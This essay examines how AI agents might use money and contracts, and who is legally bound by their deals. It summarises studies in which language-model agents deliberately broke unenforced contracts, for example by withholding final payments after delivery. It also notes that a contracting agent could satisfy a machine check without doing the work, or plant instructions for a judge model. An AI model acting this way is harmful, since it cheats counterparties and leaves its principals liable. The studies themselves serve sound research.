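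Kocherlakota proves that, in a large class of economies where no outside authority enforces promises, any distribution of goods traders can reach with money can also be reached without it if everyone knows the full history of transactions. According to his more technical paper, *Money is Memory* (1996), a complete record can sometimes achieve more than money.

Software agents could come closer to this than people, because they can log every transaction and check the log before each deal. However, a ledger that keeps one balance per account and rejects payments from empty accounts is electronic money. Kocherlakota's alternative lets traders respond to the whole history, for instance by helping an agent that has been generous and then unlucky. It also requires lasting identities. If new accounts can receive goods on credit, an agent can run up debts, abandon its account and open another. Opening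 a new account brings no such advantage when sellers require payment up front.

A full history can also reveal too much. Kocherlakota's example is a health insurer that sees a customer's past medical purchases, infers a hereditary heart condition and refuses cover. A trading agent's history could similarly reveal how much its principal is willing to pay. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun et al., 2026) tested the effect of such knowledge on ten recent models, in auctions where three buyers and three sellers each named one price. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the traders ranked by value and cost. When they knew every value and cost exactly, buyers and sellers demanded more from each other, trades failed, and the figure fell to 64.1%. But the effect depended on the model and the task. In a bartering game, knowing exact values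 raised Claude Sonnet 5's result from 72.1% to 85.6%.

### Would agents still need money if search were free?

The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1937 that using a market is itself expensive, because traders have to find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side performs. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could "dramatically reduce" these transaction costs. An agent can collect many quotes at once, and it can start negotiating next year's holiday rental now, because its time costs little. Shahidi and colleagues also expect new costs. Employers may be overwhelmed by job applications that take no effort to send, and sellers may make their prices harder to compare. They leave the net effect on welfare open.

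Effortless search would not by itself remove such agents' need for money. Money is useful when three conditions hold together: two traders rarely have what each other wants, traders cannot rely on promises, and nobody has a complete record of past dealings. Effortless search addresses only the first. A could find B and C at once and propose a three-way swap, but B would have to give its translations to A and rely on C, to whom it gives nothing, for its freight data.

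In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Krishnan and Imas (2026) tested barter among language model agents. Each agent started with its own good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. It succeeded if it got the good it wanted. Barter worked in the smallest groups, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the transactions succeeded. Adding a central planner improved the results only slightly.

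Krishnan and Imas then let the agents issue IOUs, which are written promises to repay. Some trades followed, but the system did not scale. No agent began using another's IOU as money, although the models could explain in conversation that this would be sensible. Finally, they introduced money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers. Every agent got what it wanted, and the work grew only in proportion to the number of agents. With eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

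### Was it the money or the exchange?

The barter result is not very surprising, because if wants are random, only about one agent in seven in a group of eight can get what it wants through a direct swap. However well they haggle, the rest have to accept goods they don't want and pass them on, or arrange a ring of trades. When two agents each have what the other wants, the best current models barter very well. Erdogan and colleagues paired agents that each preferred the resource the other had in abundance, and gave them up to eight messages to agree on an exchange. GPT-6 Sol achieved 97.7% of the possible gains when each agent knew how the other ranked the resources.

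The planner's failure is harder to explain. In this small economy, the planner needed to know only one want per agent. The exchange satisfied every want, so a planner that knew them all could have done the same by sending each good to the agent that wanted it. The failure must have come from how the planner reasoned or how the agents communicated with it. Krishnan and Imas connect it with Friedrich Hayek's argument that no planner can gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people, but the experiment provides little evidence about planning in general.

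In a market of N agents, a ring of trades can be found within N steps. The search starts with any agent, goes to the owner of what that agent wants, then to the owner of what the second agent wants, and so on until it returns to an agent it has already visited, which closes a ring. Top trading cycles, one of the matching procedures that Hoshino and colleagues tested, works this way and uses no money. Krishnan and Imas also suggest that the difficulty of multi-party deals may grow with the factorial of N, which is enormous even for 12 agents, but that is roughly the number of possible rings, and finding one takes far less work.

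The last stage of the experiment therefore changed too much at once. It introduced a means of payment, but also a single place to trade, where agents no longer had to find and persuade a partner. Prices stayed fixed in the eight-agent run, so the agents did not have to discover them. A further experiment could separate these effects by giving one group money but still making its agents meet in pairs, and giving another group an exchange that finds rings without money. If the second group did as well as the agents on the original exchange, the improvement would be due to the exchange rather than to money.

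The agents' habits may also matter. Krishnan's later essay *Homo Agenticus* calls agents "autarkic by default" because they prefer finishing a job alone to trading, asking or waiting. Such a preference would limit both barter and IOUs, and different training might remove it.

### Why names spread and IOUs do not

Language models can develop shared conventions without anyone in charge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 agents play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each chose one of ten letters. Both gained points if they chose the same letter and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings and did not know it belonged to a larger group. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

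A name needs only a small lead to spread. If 15% of potential partners say one letter and every other letter is less common, that letter is already the best choice. Each agent that switches to it increases the lead and learns at once whether the choice worked. In one two-letter version, agents that matched in their first meeting kept their letter 99.4% of the time, and those that did not match switched 97.3% of the time.

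Accepting an IOU is riskier than adopting a name. Suppose A gives up computing time worth $6 to it for C's IOU, hoping to exchange the IOU with B for translations worth $10. A can expect to gain only if the chance that B will accept the IOU is above 60%. When few agents accept IOUs, those who do lose by it, so the practice dies out where a name with the same support would spread. A also can't tell whether it chose well until B decides, and C's promise may be worth less than someone else's. Krishnan and Imas's agents also had to come up with a new use for a promise, while the agents in the naming game picked from a list.

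In *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026), six agents shared a world for 25 days. Each started with 38 units of "energy", paid 3 units a day plus a small charge for each call to its model, and was eliminated if it ran out. Agents could earn more energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three were available each day. They had no instructions on how to deal with one another. In a trial world with no paid work, the agents talked and held elections but transferred nothing. In the 12 main worlds, they made 86 transfers, including some loans that the borrowers repaid. Thirty-two of the transfers enabled the recipient to pay its next daily charge.

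The designers supplied the energy accounts and the transfer function, so this does not show that money can emerge among agents. But one variation comes close to testing fiat money. In four worlds, Zhang and Shang kept the balances and transfers but made energy useless, so that running out had no effect. The agents could still have used it to pay one another for access to the puzzles, but they made only one transfer, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. Instead they bartered favours, and five times an agent voted for a candidate and got a puzzle in return. The evidence is thin, because almost all of the drop came from the two worlds that ran on GPT models.

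It fits the argument about taxes, however. When every agent owed a daily charge in energy, each could be sure that the others would want energy, and none had to risk being the first to accept it. A marketplace operator could create the same certainty for a new token, including a separate currency for agents, by charging its fees in that token.

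## Do contracts make agents keep their promises?

Money lets an agent buy from a stranger if the payment and the goods change hands at the same time. But many useful deals can't be completed all at once. Suppose agent A offers agent B $10 for a translation that B will deliver tomorrow. The translation is worth $15 to A and costs B $6 to produce, so A would gain $5 and B would gain $4. But if A pays in advance, B gains $4 by delivering and $10 by not delivering. If A expects this, it will not pay, and neither side gains anything. Paying after delivery has the same problem, because A can take the translation and keep its money.

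In the hold-up problem, one side commits money or effort first, and the other can then default or demand better terms. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person who pays a builder for a house that will not be ready for over a year. The buyer can often rely on the builder's reputation. An AI agent may have no stable reputation, because its principal can start and stop copies of it at will. Its promises may therefore be worth nothing unless something else backs them.

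### A transfer that depends on what each agent does

In research on cooperation between AI systems, a formal contract is an agreement to transfer money or reward between the parties depending on how they act. For example, B could agree to pay A $10 if no translation arrives by midnight. B would then gain nothing by defaulting and $4 by delivering. Any transfer above $6 would make B deliver.

The same device works in the flooding game, in which A and B share a database and each does better by flooding it. Suppose they sign a contract that requires an agent that floods alone to pay the other t dollars. If B moderates, A has to pay t dollars for flooding, as it would pay the operator's fine, so A does better by moderating when t is above 2. If B floods, A gets t dollars from B by moderating and $1 by flooding, so A does better by moderating when t is above 1. Moderating is therefore each agent's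 best choice, whatever the other does, when t is above 2. The table shows the payoffs when t is 3, with A's first.

| | B is moderate | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A is moderate** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A floods** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

The operator kept the fine, but under the contract the money goes to the injured agent. This matters in the hour when A has an urgent shipment and sole use of the service is worth $9 to it. A then floods the service, pays B $3 and keeps $6, while B gets the same $3 it would have earned from moderate use. Lawyers call this an efficient breach, because A gains and B loses nothing. If the contract had set the transfer at $50, A would have held back, and the two together would have earned $6 instead of $9.

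The contract works only if the transfer is certain. A can still flood, but it cannot then refuse to pay, because the software moves the money. The contract therefore discourages flooding by penalizing it (enforcement) and makes non-payment impossible (regimentation). This kind of formal contract cannot be broken, which is a large assumption to make about any real agreement.

In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Haupt, Christoffersen and Damani (2024; earlier version 2022) tested contracts between programs that learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They used single-move games and simulations of traffic, pollution and shared resources. Their central theorem is that agents always reach the largest possible total reward if they play rationally at every stage, can observe everything relevant, and can choose from a rich enough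 set of contracts, though one agent may end up with most of the reward. In the tests, the designers fixed the form of the contract, and the programs bargained only over a number in it.

### Contracts compared with repetition and reputation

Language models can draft the contracts themselves. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had them do so in four games where each player is tempted to act against the common interest. The games were a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a shared pot, a trust game and a traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, the closest of the four to hold-up, one player can invest and the other can keep the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other.

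The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen 3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They were told to maximise their own points. In the plain games, all except GPT-4o defected almost every time.

Tewolde and colleagues then added one mechanism at a time. Under repetition, the same players had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. Under reputation, each player met new partners and saw what they had done in recent rounds. Under mediation, players could hand their decision to a third party whose plan they all knew in advance. Under contract, each player proposed a set of transfers, the players voted on the proposals, and each decided whether to accept the winning one. The table shows the average score, where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population in which the more successful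 models became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, including partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | not measured |
| Reputation, partners' own record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Incentives alone do not explain these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that rational players can sustain full cooperation under each kind of mechanism, provided that repeated play is likely enough to continue. In the flooding game, for example, if B responds to A's flooding by flooding in every later round, A gains $2 once and then loses $2 in each later round. Moderation is therefore worthwhile if A expects at least one more round on average, which requires a continuation probability of at least 50%. At a continuation probability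 of 80%, A can expect four more rounds.

The models used some mechanisms better than others. Under the reputation mechanism, they cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Contracts were easier for them to use because, once a contract is in force, a player can often see that cooperating is in its interest without predicting anyone's behaviour.

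The players still have to agree on a good contract. The proof does not rule out an outcome in which everyone rejects every contract and defects, because one player's signature has no effect if the others refuse. Good contracts were also harder to draft in some games. In the trust game, most models' proposals would have made cooperation a rational choice only 50% to 67% of the time, compared with 83% for Claude Sonnet's.

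The agents also gained unequally from the contracts. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet scored 0.56 and GPT-4o 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A principal with a generous agent could therefore lose from a contract that benefits the group.

No player in these games could refuse to make a transfer it had accepted. The score of 0.80 measures how well the models chose and used contracts under perfect enforcement, not whether they would have paid voluntarily.

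### What agents do when nobody enforces the contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) tests contracts without enforcement. In its test, called ContractSim, a customer and a caterer agree on an 11-week contract for pizza, pasta and soup, with payments in odd weeks and deliveries in even weeks. In the harder versions, ingredient prices vary, some ingredients spoil and others never arrive. The parties cannot talk or renegotiate after signing, and the customer cannot get a refund for undelivered food.

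To study whether agents keep contracts separately from how they negotiate them, Sajja and Zimmermann wrote 180 contracts and gave them to Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model played both roles. The main opponent was a program that kept to the contract until it detected a breach by the other side, and then protected itself. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first and its average payoff. The last row shows the results when the same program took the model's place.

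| | Customer broke first | Customer's payoff | Supplier broke first | Supplier's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | $347.1 | 41.7% | $53.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | $355.8 | 16.1% | $40.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | $366.1 | 28.9% | $54.7 |
| Program that keeps its word | 0.0% | $343.8 | 2.8% | $49.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the last payment after the caterer had delivered everything. This is a simple case of the hold-up problem, because the caterer had already paid for the ingredients and had no later delivery to withhold in return.

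Difficulty alone does not explain the broken contracts, since defection stayed common when the chance that a careful supplier could fulfil the contract rose from 55% to 95%. Sajja and Zimmermann also had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the agents' reasoning and classify their first breaches. On average across the three models, 94% of customers' breaches and 56% of suppliers' breaches were deliberate. The models differed widely as suppliers: 89% of Claude's breaches were deliberate, while two-thirds of Gemini's were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients. Better planning would therefore prevent many of Gemini's breaches but few of Claude's. These labels come from a single pass by one model, and 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's breaches as a customer had no usable reasoning to classify.

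The models were told to maximise their own profit or utility, so breaking an unenforced contract was one way to follow their instructions. Sajja and Zimmermann then added a sentence to the instructions. In one version, they told the agent to avoid breaking the contract unilaterally. In another, they told it that it was in a repeated game and might lose future contracts with the same partner. With such guidance, defection fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

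The agents earned less when Sajja and Zimmermann used both kinds of guidance. Customers' payoffs fell towards the $343.8 earned by the program that keeps its word. GPT-5.6 Sol lost most of its $22 advantage, which had come largely from not paying its caterer. Suppliers earned well below the program's profit of $49.0, so they lost more than they had gained by breaking promises. They may have bought more ingredients than they needed as a precaution, although the experiment does not establish this.

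The sentence about repeated play, which Sajja and Zimmermann call an institutional incentive, only described an institution. The game did not repeat, and no partner could refuse a future contract. The result therefore shows that the models responded to a believable threat. A principal that wanted its agent to default could leave the sentence out, and an agent that discovered nobody carried out the threat might stop responding to it.

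The agents' honesty also depended on the game's setting. Sajja and Zimmermann recast one of the games, a catering contract, as a contract for hosting AI models, with the same structure and odds but all prices multiplied by 1,000. Claude Opus 5 was the first to break the catering contract in 32% of games and the hosting contract in 57%, averaged over both roles and several opponents. Gemini's rate barely changed. A seller could not safely use an agent's conduct in one market to predict its behavior in another.

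### The same promises with and without enforcement

To measure what enforcement adds, an experiment has to test the same agents with both enforced and unenforced promises. Wyse and colleagues did this in CT-Bench, where two players cross a board of 16 squares, most of them red or blue, and give up a chip of the matching colour for each square they enter. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player scores 20 points for reaching the far corner plus 5 for each chip it has left, or nothing if it doesn't get there.

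The players can promise to pay for each other's moves, but either can later refuse. Each chip a player keeps is worth 5 points, so a player that no longer needs help has a reason to refuse. The temptation is greatest when both squares next to the goal have the same colour, because the player with chips of that colour can accept help earlier in the game and then leave its partner stranded two steps from the goal.

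Six models (GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, two Llama 4 models and two Qwen 3 models) played against copies of themselves on 80 boards. On 20 boards both players could finish alone, on 20 each needed the other's help, and on 40 only one needed help. The models were told that they were selfish and should cooperate only if they would strictly benefit. Without contracts, Haiku broke 1% of its promises and the smaller Qwen model broke 94%.

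In the contract versions, the players first had up to eight turns to agree on which squares each would pay for. In one kind of contract, the agreement became a list that software could execute. When a player entered a listed square, the software took the chip from its partner, and a partner without the chip immediately scored zero. The other kind left the agreement in ordinary language. Before each move, a judge model read the whole negotiation and decided whether the agreement covered that move. If it did, the software transferred the chip.

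Across all boards and models, players averaged 77% of the best possible joint score without a contract, 89% with a coded contract and 75% with a natural-language one. Scores varied widely between models. Wyse and colleagues also paired GPT-4.1 with Haiku and with the smaller Qwen model. The table gives the average score per player on the boards where each player needed the other. The best possible average is 70. Figures for mixed pairs combine both orders of play.

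| Players | No contract | Coded contract | Natural-language contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Haiku | 70.0 | 65.0 | 39.1 |
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku | 65.9 | 60.0 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 | 60.9 | 63.5 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4.1 and small Qwen | 15.7 | 53.7 | 30.5 |
| Small Qwen and small Qwen | 5.8 | 50.0 | 42.5 |

Two copies of Haiku kept their promises and reached the best possible score without a contract. In the mixed games with GPT-4.1, Haiku kept all 81 of its promises, although GPT-4.1 kept only 81 of its 109. A coded contract did not help these pairs and may have left them slightly worse off, though with only 20 boards the drop could be chance.

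Whether the small Qwen model kept its promises depended almost entirely on enforcement. When it moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it used GPT-4.1's chips to finish and then stopped helping. Qwen averaged 51.5 points and GPT-4.1 only 3.2. With a coded contract, Qwen averaged 65.2 and GPT-4.1 48.5, so even Qwen, which had been defaulting, did better. A principal that doesn't know what kind of agent its own will meet has good reason to want enforcement, even if its own agent is honest.

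A binding contract is not necessarily a good deal for everyone who signs it. On the boards where only one player needed help, coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% on average but did not significantly change the stronger player's score. Both players did better than they could have done alone in only 6% of these games. The stronger players often signed balanced agreements when they could have asked for more.

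These models are older than those in ContractSim, and they played only one-off games between two players, so their promise-keeping rates are a poor guide to current agents. The comparison between columns is more informative because the same models played the same boards with and without enforcement.

### Why the natural-language contracts did worse

Wyse and colleagues found only three errors among the 1,155 moves that the judge approved, so misreading seems unlikely to be the main explanation. In each case, the judge had confused a square with a nearby one in the agreement. The count leaves out moves that the judge wrongly refused, so its true error rate could be higher.

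The players' behaviour after signing explains more. On the boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 of the four squares needed per game, so the players had to arrange the rest during play. They proposed 3.0 further exchanges per game under a coded contract, but only 1.4 under a natural-language one. When players declined to trade, they gave the contract as a reason 94% of the time under a natural-language contract and 74% of the time under a coded one.

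They treated an agreement with gaps as if it covered everything. Both players finished in 46% of these games, compared with 61% of games with no contract. A gap may be easier to notice in a short list of squares than in several pages of bargaining. If so, an agent could get the benefits of both by negotiating in ordinary language and then listing what the agreement covers and what it leaves open.

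### What a contract leaves out

A complete contract specifies what happens in every possible situation. Real contracts are almost always incomplete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties probably do not intend the buyer to pay for rotten peas, or the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop. A program that pays $200 when a scale registers 100 pounds would pay for the rotten peas. If it also charged a penalty for late delivery, it would charge the seller after the hurricane.

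The programmer could add a rule for hurricanes, then one for floods, strikes and closed roads. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give several reasons why the list would never be complete. The parties cannot foresee everything, and covering a rare event may cost more than it saves. One side may also stay silent about a known risk because raising it would worsen its terms. AI agents could make drafting much cheaper, but that helps only with events that somebody thinks to mention.

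Even if contracts become easy to draft, some facts will still be plain to the parties but impossible to prove to whoever enforces the contract. Under the contract at the start of this section, B pays A $10 if no translation arrives by midnight. B could send a page of nonsense at 11:59. A would see that the page was useless, but software that checks only whether a file has arrived would treat B's promise as kept. Code can apply a rule exactly, but someone still has to choose facts that a machine can measure, and an agent can then satisfy the measurement without doing the job.

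Human contracts survive these gaps because courts and informal understandings support them. Courts supply terms that the parties left out, such as a requirement that the peas be fit to eat. Parties sometimes leave a gap on purpose, expecting a judge to fill it later with better information than they have when they sign. Parties also rely on relational contracts, informal understandings that hold because each side values the future relationship. A regular buyer might accept a late delivery after a storm and expect similar patience when its own payment is late.

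Relational contracts depend on shared norms about what is reasonable. Hadfield and Koh ask how developers could build agents that can use these norms, and note that such contracts also need flexible transfers of money or something like it. An agent that pursues only a narrow target, such as the number of customers served, may have nothing to offer in return for a partner's patience. It may also have no future dealings to protect if its principal replaces it after each task.

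Agents have not been good at anticipating gaps in their own contracts. When Sajja and Zimmermann let three models negotiate catering contracts with one another, 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in agreement, but none of the contracts included a fallback clause, such as a smaller payment if the delivery fell short. In one of the most uncertain settings, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The agents did write fallback clauses when advised to consider them, but the contracts became hardly any easier to fulfil.

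A contract in natural language can include terms like "fresh peas" or "unless the weather prevents delivery" without defining every case, which leaves the details to whoever settles a dispute. But a party that wants to default can argue that a flexible term allows it, and an honest party can misread the term. In ContractSim, misreadings caused about 6% of customers' classified breaches and 9% of suppliers', though they caused 18% of GPT-5.6 Sol's as a supplier. These contracts stated exact prices, quantities and dates. Vaguer ones would probably cause more honest mistakes and make deliberate breaches harder to identify.

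Flexible terms also need a trustworthy interpreter. The judge in CT-Bench had the easy task of deciding whether the players had mentioned a particular square. Much of what courts contribute is deciding what would be fair in a situation that neither party discussed, and the judge did not have to do this. It also read text written by the players, who would have a reason to plant instructions for it there if real money were at stake. Wyse and colleagues expect coded contracts to do less well in volatile settings where the parties cannot foresee every outcome, but their game boards did not include unforeseen events.

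For the translation, a marketplace could use software to hold A's $10 and release it to B after delivery unless A complained within a day. If A complained, a person or a separate model would read what B had sent and decide who should get the money.

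## Who is legally bound when an agent makes a deal?

If agent B sends a page of nonsense and gets the $10 anyway, A's principal may want to sue, but it cannot sue B. A court can only order a legal person to pay, meaning a human being or an organisation, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts and appear in court. US law does not treat AI systems as legal persons, as Hoppe (2026) explains in *Are Contracts Made by AI Agents Legally Enforceable?*. An AI system can manage assets and enter transactions, but it cannot own the assets or be sued when a transaction fails. The law therefore has to attribute the agent's acts to somebody else, usually its principal.

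*Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reports that an AI agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set the prices and hired the staff of a small San Francisco shop since April 2026. A supplier that Luna failed to pay would have a claim against whoever owns the business, even if no human there knew about the order.

### The agent as a tool

The law has long had rules for people who make deals on behalf of others. An employee has actual authority to bind an employer if the employer's words or conduct gave the employee good reason to think the employer wanted the deal. The employee can also bind the employer through apparent authority, if the employer gave the other party good reason to think the employer wanted the deal. If the employee has neither kind of authority, the employer usually isn't bound by the deal.

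The rules of agency law do not apply directly to software. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent is not an "agent" in the legal sense. Whoever uses it is bound roughly as if they had signed the contract themselves.

The main American statute, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, takes the same approach. Every state except New York has enacted it. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without review by an individual. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of" what they did or the terms they reached. The official commentary treats such a program as a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts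 made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

The Uniform Act gives some protection against mistakes, mainly to humans. Someone who types 100 instead of 10 when buying from a seller's program can cancel if the program offered no chance to correct the error and the buyer acts promptly. A principal whose own agent makes the same error has no such right and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

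The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. A model law is a template with no force until a legislature enacts it. Under this one, an automated system's action is attributed by whatever procedure the parties agreed on, or, if they agreed on none, to the person who uses the system to perform it. The Model Law also offers legislatures a rule that the Uniform Act lacks: the other side may not rely on an action if the party behind the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew or should have known that. A seller whose agent offered a $2,000 laptop for $2 might therefore escape the sale, since most buyers would realise that something had gone wrong.

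### Trades at 250 times the market price

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide what a party "knows" when software does all its trading. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set prices from the orders on the platform. In April 2017, an oversight by Quoine stopped the software that supplied most of those orders. Without enough data, B2C2's program used a fallback price set by its programmer and offered to sell ether at about 10 bitcoin each, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin.

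Quoine's software then calculated that some customers who had borrowed to trade no longer had enough collateral. It automatically closed their positions by buying ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades. B2C2 sued because the platform's terms said a filled order was irreversible.

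Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. In the law Singapore shares with England, one side's mistake can undo a contract if it concerns a term of the contract and the other side knew about it. No one at B2C2 knew of the trades when they happened. The majority held that where programs are deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, a court should consider what the programmer knew between writing the program and the making of the contract. The court should ask whether the programmer realised that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and meant to profit from that.

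B2C2's programmer had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin to protect the firm when data ran out, not to trap anyone. The customers had wrongly assumed that the platform would work normally and trade near the market price, but they were not mistaken about the price term itself, so theirs was not the kind of mistake that could undo the contracts. Four of the five judges therefore held that the contracts stood and that Quoine had broken its agreement by reversing them. The fifth, Jonathan Mance, would have allowed the reversal because any reasonable trader who learned of the prices would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

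Mance's approach is easier to apply to a language model. The majority's approach requires a programmer who chose the price, or at least the rule that produced it. A language-model agent's developer trained it for general use, and its principal may have written only one sentence of instructions, so it is possible that neither of them thought about ether. If only human knowledge counted, a principal could also benefit from not checking what its agent does. The agent could recognise and exploit other people's obvious errors, and the principal could truthfully say that no person knew about them.

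### An airline's chatbot

A company can be liable for a false statement by its software even if the statement creates no contract. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. According to another page of the site, the airline gave no such refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

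In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, representatives or a chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page more than another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

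The decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were easy, because the airline had put the chatbot in front of its customers to answer just this kind of question. Still, it shows that a company gains little by blaming its software. An American case has tested whether the software's supplier can also be held responsible. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination claim to proceed against Workday, whose software screens job applicants, on the theory that the company itself, rather than its program, was acting as the employers' agent.

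Neither case involved a language model that negotiated and closed a deal. In August 2026, Hoppe still said that a court "will eventually decide" whether such deals are enforceable.

### What did the principal authorise?

Suppose a principal gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail platform. The agent orders $400,000 of garden furniture on 60 days' credit, and the furniture does not sell. If the law treats the agent as a tool, the principal owes the $400,000, as if the principal had placed the order.

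A court might find that harsh and draw on the rules on human agents. It would then have to decide whether the instruction authorised borrowing. The principal could argue that the stake was the limit. The supplier could reply that multiplying money tenfold requires taking risks, and that it never saw the instruction, only an agent with access to the principal's business account. Both arguments are reasonable, because the principal specified the goal but almost nothing about how to reach it. A signed record of the agent's spending limits would settle some of these disputes, if the supplier could check it before shipping.

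Foreseeability raises a similar problem when the deal harms someone else. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is told to reduce transaction costs and routes a payment through an intermediary that gets its principal into trouble with regulators. Whether the harm counts as foreseeable depends on how broadly the court describes it. Few principals would foresee the use of that particular intermediary, but many would foresee that an agent told only to cut costs might take an improper shortcut. A capable agent with a loose instruction can act in many ways its principal doesn't expect.

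### A registered human or an artificial person

Hadfield and Koh set out two possible routes to accountability. One is to require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or organisation who is responsible for everything the agent does. The other is to give agents legal personhood, so that they can sue and be sued in their own names. An agent would then need assets in its own name and under its control, so that a court could seize them to pay damages.

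Registration is close to what the Uniform Act already does. The supplier of garden furniture would know whom to sue without investigating what the agent was allowed to do. The registered party would also have a reason to supervise the agent, restrict it or choose a safer one.

The objection to making users fully liable for their agents is that the law rarely makes people pay for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. Hadfield and Koh point out that even strict product liability, which does not require carelessness, has exceptions for unforeseeable misuse and intervening causes. It is also unclear whether users will have reliable technical means of controlling their agents. If they do not, full liability will deter some of them from using agents without making the remaining agents much safer. The developer may be better able to prevent the fault, but would have less reason to do so if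 the user always paid.

Legal personhood for an agent lets its principal limit losses to a fixed sum, as shareholders do, which makes more ventures worth trying. It also provides a defendant when no human did anything wrong. An article on Technical.ly argues that a company run by an AI would have to obey the law like any other, and that courts could order it to pay damages or stop what it was doing.

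But a fixed sum weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose an agent finds a plan that earns its principal $6,000 and has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm to strangers. The expected harm is $10,000, which is more than the plan earns. The table shows what happens if the plan goes ahead and the principal can lose only the assets a court can reach.

| Who answers for the agent | Wealth a court can reach | Principal's expected result | Strangers' expected uncompensated loss |
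|---|---|---|---|
| Registered person | $2 million | −$4,000 | $0 |
| Registered person | $100,000 | +$5,000 | $9,000 |
| Agent's own company | $100,000 | +$5,000 | $9,000 |
| Agent's own company | $700,000 | −$1,000 | $3,000 |

The two forms give the same result when claimants can reach the same amount of wealth. A registration scheme would fail if people could register their agents to someone with no money. Requiring a company for agents to hold more than $600,000 would deter this plan. Compulsory insurance could work with either form, since an insurer that understood the plan would charge at least $10,000 to cover it. But the right amount is hard to set because nobody has a long record of the losses such agents cause.

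Like a fine, the threat of losing its assets works only on an agent that treats this as a loss. Both routes also depend on telling agents apart. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that many agents may start as identical copies, which would make this hard.

### Delaware's company run by an agent

Delaware, where more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated, is considering a mixture of the two. After the state legislature passed a resolution on the subject, the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025) set up a group to design a trial of AI agents in corporate governance. The resulting draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company (AIC), which would be managed by an AI agent and could own property, make contracts and be sued.

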